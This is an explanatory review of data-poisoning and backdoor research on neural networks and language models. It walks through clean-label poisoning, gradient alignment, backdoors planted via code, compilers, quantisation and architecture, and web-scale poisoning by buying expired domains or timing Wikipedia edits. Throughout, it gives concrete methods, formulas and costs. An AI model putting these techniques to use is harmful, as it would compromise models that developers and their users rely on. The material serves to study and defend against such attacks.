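In targeted poisoning, an attacker who controls the labels can add the target image to the training data with the wrong label, and the network will probably memorise it. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) assumes that somebody else labels the images correctly.

Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify a particular photograph of a fish, t, as a dog. They start with a photograph of a dog, b, and compute the poison

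p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

Here f(x) is the image's features, the values in the network's last hidden layer. The first term moves the poison's features towards those of the fish, and the second keeps the poison's pixels close to those of the dog. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms.

A person would label the poison image "dog", but its features in the network are close to those of the fish. When the victim trains the network to classify the poison as a dog, the decision boundary moves so that the poison falls on the dog side, and the fish usually does too.

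The attack works best when the victim takes a published network, freezes its feature layers and trains only the last layer. Shafahi and colleagues tested this with an Inception network, 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, and one poisoned image per trial. The attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets, and accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. They acknowledge that a 100% success rate is not typical of such tasks. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could always fit the poisoned image.

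When the researchers retrained all the layers of a smaller network on CIFAR-10, one poison was no longer enough. Retraining changed the early layers until the poison's features were again close to those of other images in its labelled class, while the target's features stayed where they were. The attack worked again when the researchers blended the target into each poison at 30% opacity and used 50 poisons made from different images.

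With these changes, the network classified a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. Success also depended on the target. When the attacker wanted aeroplanes classified as frogs, the attack succeeded 53% of the time for random targets and 70% for those that the clean network had classified with the least confidence. Fifty images are only 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, but the blended copy changes an image much more than the faint noise in other attacks does, and it becomes noticeable at 50% opacity.

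These experiments still favoured the attacker, who knew the weights from which the victim's training started. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) points out that different networks compute different features, so a poison that collides with the target in one network may not in another. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's network can optimise the poisons against several networks at once.

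### Gradient alignment

A victim who trains from scratch starts with random weights, so the attacker has no fixed features to exploit. Geiping and colleagues therefore targeted the training steps. Training on the target with the wrong label would produce a gradient that pushes the weights towards the error. The attacker cannot add this example, but can alter other images so that their gradients push the weights in nearly the same direction.

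Let g be the gradient for the target with the wrong label, and h the sum of the gradients for the poisons with their correct labels. The attacker minimises

1 − (g · h) / (‖g‖ × ‖h‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. For a model with two weights, the gradients g = (3, 4) and h = (4, 3) give 1 − 24/25 = 0.04, so they are close to perfectly aligned. If h were (−4, 3), at a right angle to g, the result would be 1.

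To get an otter classified as a dog, the attacker selects some ordinary dog photographs and a network already trained on clean data. They add random noise to the photographs, compute both gradients and adjust the noise to align them, keeping each pixel's change within the budget. They do this for 250 steps from each of eight random starts and keep the best result. The network's weights stay fixed, so the attacker doesn't have to simulate the victim's training.

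The attacker aligns the gradients for only one set of weights, but the victim's weights change at every step. Geiping and colleagues proved that training will reduce the attacker's loss if the alignment persists and the steps are small enough. The alignment persisted in a training run they measured. For most of a run on clean data, training pushed the weights away from the attacker's intended error.

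They compared several methods on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, 1% of the training set. All the victim networks trained from scratch. Each figure is an average over ten targets, with eight newly trained networks per target.

| Method | Six-layer network, ε = 32 out of 255 | ResNet-18, ε = 16 out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 52.5% | 1.3% |
| Feature collision with the poisons centred on the target | 78.8% | 3.8% |
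| MetaPoison | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| Gradient alignment | 86.3% | 90.0% |

Feature collision thus works moderately well on a shallow network trained from scratch and almost never on a deeper one. The researchers put its formula into their own attack procedure, without the blended copies of the target that Shafahi and colleagues had used. But feature collision also never succeeded against ResNet-18 on a separate benchmark with a budget of 8, where gradient alignment succeeded in 45% of cases.

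On that benchmark, gradient alignment succeeded only 8% of the time against a different architecture, VGG11. Computing the poisons on a mixture of six networks that included VGG11 raised the success rate to 35%. Many developers randomly shift, crop and mirror the training images, which can also make poisoning less effective. In one test, this reduced the success rate from 100% to 32.5%, but the rate rose to 91.3% when the attacker applied the same changes while computing the poisons.

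The method is fast enough to use on ImageNet, which has more than a million training images. Poisoning 0.05% of them, with a budget of 8, caused the chosen error in 80% of ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch. Computing the poisons took less than four hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days for MetaPoison.

Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned dataset to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains models for its customers without revealing how. They poisoned 0.1% of the images with a larger budget of 32. The attacker's class was among the model's five most likely answers in all five runs, but came first in only one. They tried a single target, so the experiment shows that the poisons had some effect on an unknown system but gives little evidence of how often the attack would succeed.

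### Poisoning one group of inputs

A targeted attack requires the attacker to know the exact input in advance, and an availability attack is easy to notice. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, proposed an intermediate attack that aims to cause errors on a group of similar inputs, including ones nobody has seen yet, while keeping the model's answers correct on everything else. *Fragile Giants* (2024) likewise describes the target as a distribution of inputs instead of a list of points.

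The attacker first chooses a group of inputs, either by known characteristics, such as age, or by clustering examples by their features in a neural network. They then take examples of the group from a dataset similar to the victim's, give them all the same wrong label and add them to the training data. A group that is easy to separate from other inputs makes a better target, because the model can learn the wrong answer for that group without changing its other answers.

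Jagielski and colleagues measured how much poisoning raised the error rate on new members of the targeted group and on all other inputs. In one experiment, they used 126 poisoned images against a network fine-tuned on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. The error rate on the worst-affected group rose by 74 percentage points. In the attacks on the five worst-affected groups, the error rate on all other images rose by an average of 1.3 points.

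The attack can also make a model less fair. One classifier predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Its accuracy for Black women whose education had ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% when there were twice as many poisoned examples as members of that group.

These results describe the groups that suffered most, so a typical group would suffer less. The attacks on CIFAR-10 were also much weaker when the attacker formed the clusters with a different network from the victim's, with the largest increases in error at about 16 points. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tested stronger attacks that optimise both the inputs and the labels, and groups in the census data still differed widely in vulnerability.

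Gradient alignment also works better when the targets are grouped. With 500 poisons and 30 targets chosen at random from one class, Jagielski and colleagues changed the network's prediction on 7.2% of the targets. When the 30 targets came from one cluster, the rate was 13.4%. Both rates are far below the 90% for a single target in the earlier experiment, so a number of poisons that is ample for one target is much less effective against many.

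### When retraining more layers helps the attacker

Feature collision becomes harder when the victim retrains the whole network, but subpopulation poisoning became more effective. The table gives the average increase in error, in percentage points, for the five worst-affected groups when the number of poisons equalled the group's size.

| Task | Smaller or mostly frozen model | Large pretrained model, all layers retrained |
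|---|---|---|
| Gender from photographs of faces | 13.2 (last layer only) | 38.5 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 2.9 (last layers only) | 12.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.7 (small network trained from scratch) | 61.6 |

Jagielski and colleagues suggest that large models learn more specific boundaries for each group. A model with frozen features is less able to treat one group differently from the rest. Training the features helps the victim against feature collision, because the network can learn to tell the poison from the target. It has no such difference to learn in a subpopulation attack, because the poisons are ordinary members of the group with a wrong label.

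The two networks in the CIFAR-10 row differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of pretraining. The row still shows that training from scratch does not reliably protect against this attack. The comparisons for faces and film reviews are better controlled because both versions start from the same pretrained network and differ mainly in how many layers the victim retrains.

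## How is a backdoor inserted, and at which stages?

A backdoored model meets two requirements. On ordinary inputs it behaves like an honestly trained model, and on inputs that contain the trigger it does what the attacker chose. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, treat these as two tasks that one model learns together:

min over θ of the average of [α × loss(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) × loss(θ, x ⊕ t, y*)].

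Here x ⊕ t is the input with the trigger t added, y* is the attacker's label and α sets the balance between the tasks. An attacker who controls the training code can minimise this sum directly. Controlling only some of the data can give the same result indirectly, because if a share r of the training examples contain the trigger and carry the label y*, ordinary training minimises the two losses with weights 1 − r and r.

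Clean accuracy measures how often a backdoored model classifies ordinary images correctly, and the attack success rate measures how often the trigger makes it predict the target class. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) excludes images that already belong to the target class from the success rate. Otherwise, with ten equally common classes, a model that had no backdoor and classified every image correctly would have a success rate of 10%.

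### An example with ten inputs

Suppose a classifier receives a number x from 0 to 9 and computes the score x − 4.5. A positive score means class B, so 0 to 4 belong to A and 5 to 9 belong to B. Each input also has a second value, t, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The attacker adds triggered examples of all ten numbers to the training data and labels every one of them A. Training gives t a weight of −10, so the score becomes

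x − 4.5 − 10t.

An input of 9 still scores 4.5 without the trigger and belongs to B, but the trigger lowers its score to −5.5, which puts it in A. Since 4.5 is the highest possible clean score, the trigger puts every other input in A as well.

The model gives the same answers as before on clean tests, because the extra term is 0 when t is 0. Retraining on clean data does not remove this backdoor, because the gradient of the loss with respect to t's weight is a multiple of t. It is therefore zero on every clean example, and the weight stays at −10. In a deep network, the weights that detect the trigger are usually used for other things too, so further training can weaken the backdoor.

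The six routes that Gao and colleagues identify are outsourced training, pretrained models, data collection, collaborative learning, poisoned code and changes after deployment.

### Outsourced training

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who sends a network design and training data to an outside company. The customer accepts the trained network only if it does well on images withheld from the company. The company could easily pass this test and still insert a backdoor by attaching a second network that detects the trigger, but the customer would notice the changed design. Gu and colleagues asked whether the original design could both classify ordinary images correctly and respond to the trigger.

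The first test used handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. It covered all 90 pairs of a source digit and a different target digit. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered images failed to get the attacker's label. In another version, the trigger had to make the network label each digit as the next one, and this failed on 0.56% of images. Some filters in the network's first layer responded specifically to the trigger.

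They then attacked a network that finds US traffic signs in road photographs and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs labelled "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
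| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The averages changed little, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 4 to 12 points. A customer who knew the expected accuracy for each class might have become suspicious. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office. The network labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

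### Pretrained models

A user who downloads a pretrained model often replaces its last layers for a new task. This removes the attacker's target label, but the earlier layers may still detect the trigger. Gu and colleagues tested this by adapting their backdoored network for US traffic signs to Swedish ones. They kept the convolutional layers and retrained the rest from scratch on clean images.

The adapted network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. For a network adapted from a US model without a backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%, so a sticker by itself lowers accuracy only slightly. The attacker could no longer choose which wrong answer the network gave.

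The researchers then strengthened the backdoor before the transfer. They found the neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present, and multiplied their input weights by 20. Accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered Swedish signs, but it also fell to 68.3% on clean signs.

A backdoor may still work after a user retrains a published model for a new task, if the attacker can guess that task. In the latent backdoor that Gao and colleagues describe, the attacker links the trigger to the internal features of a class that the published model does not yet have, such as a particular person's face. If a user later adds that person to a face recognition system built on the model, the trigger makes the system identify anyone as that person. The attack depends on which layers the user retrains. If the attacker has tied the trigger to the 14th of 16 layers and the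 user retrains from the 10th, the success rate drops to almost zero.

### Data collection

An attacker who only contributes data has much less control. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the attacker knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data, and can add only a few images. A dishonest member of a data collection team would be in this position.

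In one study, researchers attacked face recognition systems trained on about 600,000 images. With a visual pattern as the trigger, about 50 poisoned images, less than 0.01% of the data, gave a success rate above 90%. With a single image as the trigger, five poisoned images were enough, but that backdoor responds only to inputs similar to that image. The trigger can also be a physical object. In one demonstration, the system identified people wearing a particular pair of reading glasses as the target person, but not people wearing a different pair. Attackers can also plant triggers in the web text used to pretrain language models, as the next section describes.

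Poisoned images like these carry the wrong label, so a careful developer may find them. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 training images by loss. Only 100 were poisoned, but about 20 of these were among the 300 with the highest loss, whereas a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

A clean-label attacker could instead put the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. Turner and colleagues found that this hardly works. Even at a poison rate of 25%, the attack's success rate passed 50% for only one class. A network can recognise a bird by its shape, so training does little to make it associate a pattern in the corner with the label "bird".

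They solved this by making the birds harder to recognise. They used projected gradient descent on a separate network to raise the loss on each bird image, kept the changes small enough that a person would still see a bird, and then added the trigger. The usual features are misleading in these images, so the victim's network learns to rely on the trigger instead. A second method used an image generator to blend the bird slightly with an object from another class. Both methods produced working backdoors.

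The trigger can also look suspicious. Turner and colleagues made theirs fainter to make it less noticeable, and repeated it in all four corners so that it would survive random cropping and mirroring during training. After deployment, the attacker can use the full-strength pattern for a higher success rate.

In other clean-label methods, the real trigger never appears during training. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes one that adapts the feature collision from the previous section. The attacker slightly alters ordinary images of the target class until their internal features resemble those of images with the trigger. Gao and colleagues describe another method, which exploits the software that shrinks images before training. Shrinking may keep only some of the pixels, so an attacker can adjust those pixels to form a different picture. For example, the network can receive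 a picture of a wolf labeled "sheep" because the person who labeled the full-size image saw a sheep.

Clean-label backdoors generally need more poisoned data and succeed less often than backdoors that use mislabelled examples, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). But the clean-label attack in *Narcissus* (2022) poisons only 0.05% of the training set. It also requires only examples of the target class, whereas earlier clean-label backdoors relied on knowledge of the entire training set.

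### Collaborative learning

In federated learning, the server combines the participants' models, often by averaging them, and never sees their data. Averaging offers little protection against a participant who submits an extreme value. Suppose ten participants each return a value for one weight. Nine return 2, but the tenth is an attacker who wants the shared weight to be 3. The attacker returns 12, because (9 × 2 + 12) / 10 = 3.

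A real attack has to do this for all the weights and keep the model accurate on ordinary inputs. Gao and colleagues describe an experiment in which one malicious participant, selected for a single round, replaced the shared model with a backdoored one. The attack success rate was 100% immediately afterwards, but it declined as training continued.

Several malicious participants can also split a trigger among themselves. In a distributed attack that Gao and colleagues cite, each participant trains on a different part of the trigger, such as one of four stickers. The shared model misbehaves when all the parts appear together, but not when only one does. The attack succeeded more often than a version in which every participant used the whole trigger, and it held up better when the server combined updates in ways that limit the influence of outliers. Some federated systems also encrypt individual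 updates for privacy, which makes them harder for the server to inspect.

### Poisoned code

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack changes only the code that computes the loss, so the stored training data stay clean. For each batch, the malicious code copies the inputs, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them the attacker's labels. It then computes the loss on both the original and altered inputs and returns a weighted sum.

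The attacker never sees the data, the training run or the finished model, and so cannot find a good value of α by trial and error. The code has to choose α itself. It computes the gradient for each task and picks the α that makes the combined gradient as short as possible. Suppose the gradients are (2, 0) for the main task and (0, 1) for the backdoor. The shortest combination has α = 0.2:

0.2 × (2, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0.4, 0.8).

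A small step against this gradient reduces both losses by the same amount. With equal weights the combined gradient would be (1, 0.5), and the main loss would fall four times as fast as the backdoor loss.

The researchers used the attack to plant several kinds of backdoor. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for a clean model and the second for the backdoored one.

| Main task | Trigger | Response to the trigger | Main accuracy | Backdoor accuracy |
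|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label ImageNet photographs | One pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1%, 68.9% | 0%, 99% |
| Label ImageNet photographs | A toy in the scene | Answer "hen" | 69.1%, 68.7% | 0%, 99% |
| Read two-digit numbers | Pixel pattern | Multiply the digits | 95.8%, 96.0% | 1%, 95% |
| Count faces | One pixel | Identify one of four people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |
| Rate film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | Answer "positive" | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |

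The face-counting model shows that a backdoor can leak information as well as cause mistakes, since someone who sees only the published head counts could learn whether one of the four people was in a photograph. The attacker doesn't have to do anything after deployment to trigger the film-review backdoor, because anyone who mentions Ed Wood activates it. The trigger also appeared in the ordinary test data, but in too few reviews to affect the overall accuracy.

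The malicious code slows training and uses more memory, though an attacker can reduce both effects by running it only near the end of training or on some batches. A reviewer who read the code could spot it, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the automated tests in three popular code libraries checked only the shape of the loss, not its value.

### Changes after deployment

A model's weights sit in the memory of the computer that runs it. A technique called rowhammer lets one program flip bits in another program's memory on the same machine, which is a risk for cloud services whose customers share hardware. Gao and colleagues describe a study which found that flipping 84 of 88 million bits would plant a backdoor in a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10.

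The study changed these bits in the model but did not carry out the attack on physical memory. For a network trained on ImageNet, both clean accuracy and the attack success rate fell noticeably. The attacker also needs to know the architecture and the weights. Inspecting the model before deployment does not protect against this attack, because the backdoor is inserted later.

### Backdoors in the architecture

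The backdoors described so far are all in the weights, so retraining from scratch on clean data should remove them. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) presents a backdoor in the network's architecture, which survives retraining. An attacker could publish the architecture as open-source code, which other developers would then copy and train on their own data.

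The altered design adds a connection from the input image to a late layer, and a fixed formula on this connection detects the trigger. In the first version, the formula turns each pixel value p, which ranges from −1 for black to 1 for white, into (eᵖ − 1)¹⁰. This gives about 224 for a white pixel, 0 for mid-grey and 0.01 for black. The network then takes the lowest value in each three-by-three square, so only an all-white square produces a large signal. Ordinary photographs often contain white areas, so the improved version multiplies the outputs of a white-pixel detector and a black-pixel detector, and responds to a small checkerboard instead.

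The connection adds almost nothing when the trigger is absent, and training proceeds normally. When the trigger is present, a very large number overwhelms the late layer. The formula has no adjustable weights, so training cannot change it.

The researchers planted this architectural backdoor and two weight-based ones in networks, then reset all the weights and trained them on photographs of celebrities. The weight-based backdoors disappeared, but the architectural backdoor's trigger still reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. In one example, the network labelled every triggered face "Will Smith", a label the attacker had not chosen. The formula disturbs all the classes in the same way, so the final weights determine which one the network outputs. A developer who examines the design can also spot the connection from the input to the late layer.

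Later attacks survive retraining at larger scale. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites one that kept a success rate of 96.2% after the network's weights were reset and it was retrained on ImageNet. The success rate of a BadNets backdoor fell below 2%.

### Backdoors that appear during compilation

Before a model runs on a phone or another device, a compiler usually translates it into code for that hardware. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) wrote a malicious compiler that adds a trigger detector during this step. The detector is separate from the model's own calculations, so it has no effect on clean inputs. The attack succeeded on 100% of triggered inputs.

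In text, the trigger is a particular spacing of a repeated word. The detector might check for "and" in the first, fourth and ninth positions of a passage but not in the positions between them. An attacker can write a natural-sounding passage with this spacing. The spacing that Clifford and colleagues chose does not occur anywhere in Wikipedia, so a defender is very unlikely to come across it by chance.

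Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) showed in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* that a compiler that nobody has tampered with can also activate a backdoor. Compilers reorder calculations to make them faster, which can change the result because computers round after each step. For example, (0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1 and 0.1x + 0.2 are equal on paper but may differ slightly on a computer. In the models they examined, the differences were at most about a millionth.

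The attack amplifies the small numerical differences that compilation introduces. Suppose that on a triggered input, one value in an early layer is 0.5000001 in the original model and 0.5000003 after compilation. The attacker subtracts 0.5000002, and the next step turns negative numbers into zero. The result is zero in the original model and 0.0000001 in the compiled one. The attacker trains the later layers to predict the target class when they receive this small positive value. Clean inputs must stay below the subtracted threshold, so the attacker designs a trigger beforehand that pushes the early values unusually high.

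The researchers tested six models and three compilers. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, the attack success rate was 100%, and the answers on clean inputs were unchanged.

They also searched 100 popular models with no known tampering for inputs whose predicted label changes when the model is compiled, and found some in 31 of them. They looked at inputs for which the model's two highest scores were almost equal, because a tiny rounding difference could then reverse their order. Compilation can therefore change a model's answer, but an accidental near-tie gives an attacker far less control than a planted trigger.

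### Backdoors that appear during quantisation

Many users shrink a language model by storing its weights with fewer bits, a process called quantisation. If this rounds every weight to the nearest whole number, weights of 0.6 and 1.4 both become 1, so models that behave differently at full precision can become identical. As *AGENTQ* (2026) explains, an attacker can search the models that round to the same malicious version for one that behaves well at full precision, then publish it.

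*Mind the Gap* (2025) treats quantisation as the trigger. This stretches the usual definition, because the quantised model may misbehave on ordinary inputs. *ReQOR* (2026) lists three possible effects: the model inserts the attacker's content into its replies, refuses harmless requests, or carries out harmful requests that the full-precision model refuses.

The attack works if someone checks the published model but not the quantised one. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) considers users who quantise the model on their own hardware after it has passed a security review. The attacker may not know which quantisation method these users will choose, and a backdoor designed for one rounding scheme may not work with another. Other attacks tamper with the quantisation software instead of the weights, according to *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*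 (2026).

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Testing on clean inputs misses these backdoors, but a better test might find them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are backdoors that no efficient test can detect. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

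Their first result concerns a user who can query the model but not inspect its internals. In this setting, an attacker can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on their existence.

The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats one part of the input as a message and another as its signature, and changes the classifier's output if the signature is valid. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that buys a model for loan decisions. The seller could tell a customer how to alter the last digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the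 loan. An ordinary application has practically no chance of containing a valid signature.

Someone who examined the network might notice the checker, but without the secret key they could not find an input that activates it, even after seeing other people's activated inputs.

The second result covers a user who sees everything, including the weights and the training data, but it applies only to particular kinds of network. The main example has one hidden layer with fixed random weights g and shifts b. Each hidden unit computes cos(2π(g · x + b)), and training adjusts only the weights that combine these values into a score.

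The attacker follows the training procedure exactly but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Adding a secret vector to the input then shifts the cosine in every hidden unit by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. If two hidden units have values of 0.8 and −0.3 and output weights of 1 and 2, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Reversing both signs changes the score to −0.2, so the classifier gives the opposite answer.

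To detect the pattern, a test would have to distinguish these numbers from truly random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, which cryptographers believe even quantum computers cannot solve efficiently. They give a similar construction for a network with a different type of hidden unit, under a separate assumption. Unlike the signature backdoor, the cosine backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the secret vector.

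A defender can try to remove a backdoor through further training, without detecting it first, but an attacker can block this. Researchers have proved that an attacker can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but has a gradient of zero for every loss. Gradient descent then leaves the network unchanged. A user who tried to adapt it to a new task would probably notice that the training had no effect.

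Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source must accept the risk of a backdoor. Their first result supports this for any classifier when users can only query the model. But their proof for users who can inspect the weights does not extend to ordinary deep networks, in which training changes every layer. The researchers leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the initial random weights could survive that training.

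## How much poison is needed, and can an outsider get it into a training set?

Most poisoning experiments start with the poison already in the training data. In practice, an outsider has to put it there without knowing which of the web's billions of pages a developer will use. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways around this problem.

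### Buying expired web domains

Many large image datasets contain links and captions instead of the images themselves, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. LAION-400M, for example, has about 400 million entries. Everyone who trains on it has to download the images, sometimes years after they were chosen. By then some website owners have let their domain names expire, and anyone can buy those names and put different images at the old addresses. The buyer controls only the images, because the captions are stored in the dataset.

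In LAION-400M, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. An attacker who started with the domains that cost least per image could have bought control of 0.01% of the dataset, about 40,000 images, for $60, or at least 0.05% for $1,000. New datasets have the same weakness. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000.

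Buying a domain affects only people who download the dataset afterwards. To count them, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests without returning any images. In six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total, and trained a CLIP model on the result. The model assigned a chosen picture to the attacker's class in 60% of attempts. In a second test, the poison made an image generator's safety filter reject a harmless picture in more than 90% of attempts.

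The researchers searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now returned different images, and found no malicious case. (A later section covers the open poisoning campaigns by artists and activists.) They recommended that dataset builders publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes with any change to the file. Six datasets now include these hashes. However, websites often resize or re-encode images for harmless reasons. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A developer who rejected every mismatch would discard most of the images still online.

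### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Developers who train on Wikipedia use official snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. Volunteers revert about half of all malicious edits within five minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever a page contained when it was copied.

Wikipedia's software starts a snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. The process takes nearly a day, and the software copies the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. If it reached an article five hours after the start last time, it will probably do so again. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict an article's copying time to within about 30 minutes.

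A malicious edit must be made before the snapshot, but late enough that volunteers are unlikely to revert it first. About 32% of reverted edits had lasted more than an hour. The researchers estimated that with the best timing, at least 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the snapshot. For other languages, the median was higher, at 8.2%, and the maximum was 25.3%, mainly because smaller editions have more predictable snapshots.

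The researchers based these estimates on public edit histories and made no edits themselves. Wikipedia limits rapid editing and bans vandals, so nobody could try this on every article. The 6.5% is therefore better read as the chance that a single edit succeeds than as the share of Wikipedia that someone could poison. If Wikipedia waited a day before finalising each snapshot and applied its trusted editors' corrections, the snapshots would contain about a fifth as much vandalism.

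### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open dataset for training language models. Almost all the rest come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether an attacker could reach such pages through their comment sections. They split the chance of success for a randomly chosen page into three parts:

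- The page has comments. This was true of 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl.
- The software that extracts text from the page keeps the comment, which happened 71.9% of the time.
- The page passes the filters that Dolma 3's developers use to remove short, repetitive, non-English or low-quality text. Only 5.5% did.

Multiplying the three gives the overall chance:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

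Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, so most pages fail whether or not they contain poison.

In an experiment described below, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. At this rate, an attacker would need about 250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 attempts to get that many poisoned pages into the dataset. Most would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who first looked for pages with comments would need to post only about 250 / (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300 times.

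The real numbers could be much higher. Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments with poison in stored copies of pages rather than posting on live websites, so their estimate does not account for spam protection, moderators who delete the comment, or the chance that the crawler never returns to the page. They also tested only Dolma 3's filters.

The calculation also combines two different kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues used readable question-and-answer pairs of about 38 words each, whereas the 250 documents were far longer and mostly gibberish. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In one test, this removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of false claims written in normal prose.

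Advertisements did not work as a way to insert poison, because they load only after a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl stores the page as it is before those scripts run.

### Three images for an error, 300 for a backdoor

The amount of poison an attacker needs depends on the goal. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained CLIP models on three million captioned images from the web. To cause a targeted error, they added copies of one picture with captions that described the wrong class. Three copies were enough to make the model choose that class from 1,000 options in 40% of trials.

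To plant a backdoor, the researchers added a small pattern to many different pictures and gave them captions from the target class. They needed 300 pictures for a success rate of 50%, a hundred times as many as for the attack on a single picture. This is probably because the model can memorise a single picture, but for a backdoor it has to learn that the pattern matters whatever else the picture shows.

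Carlini and Terzis then varied the number of clean images. They judged the backdoor's strength by how similar the model's internal features became for any two pictures with the pattern, because measuring success rates precisely would have required training many more models. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was equally strong in datasets of 50,000 and three million images, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, it weakened once the dataset grew beyond a million. This suggests that the number of poisoned images matters more than their percentage, as long as there are enough of them.

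### 250 documents in models of up to 13 billion parameters

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on language models at a much larger scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other half, all of the two smaller sizes, were trained on either half or twice as much text. The researchers put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data and trained three models for each combination of settings.

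Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. To test this, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted a perplexity increase of more than 50 with the trigger as a success, because the text was then noticeably garbled.

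The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 or 500 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016% for the largest model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The percentage was not decisive, because 100 documents failed in the smallest model even though their share of the training data was almost nine times that of the 250 documents that succeeded in the largest.

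Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. In one experiment, they taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poison rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples they needed.

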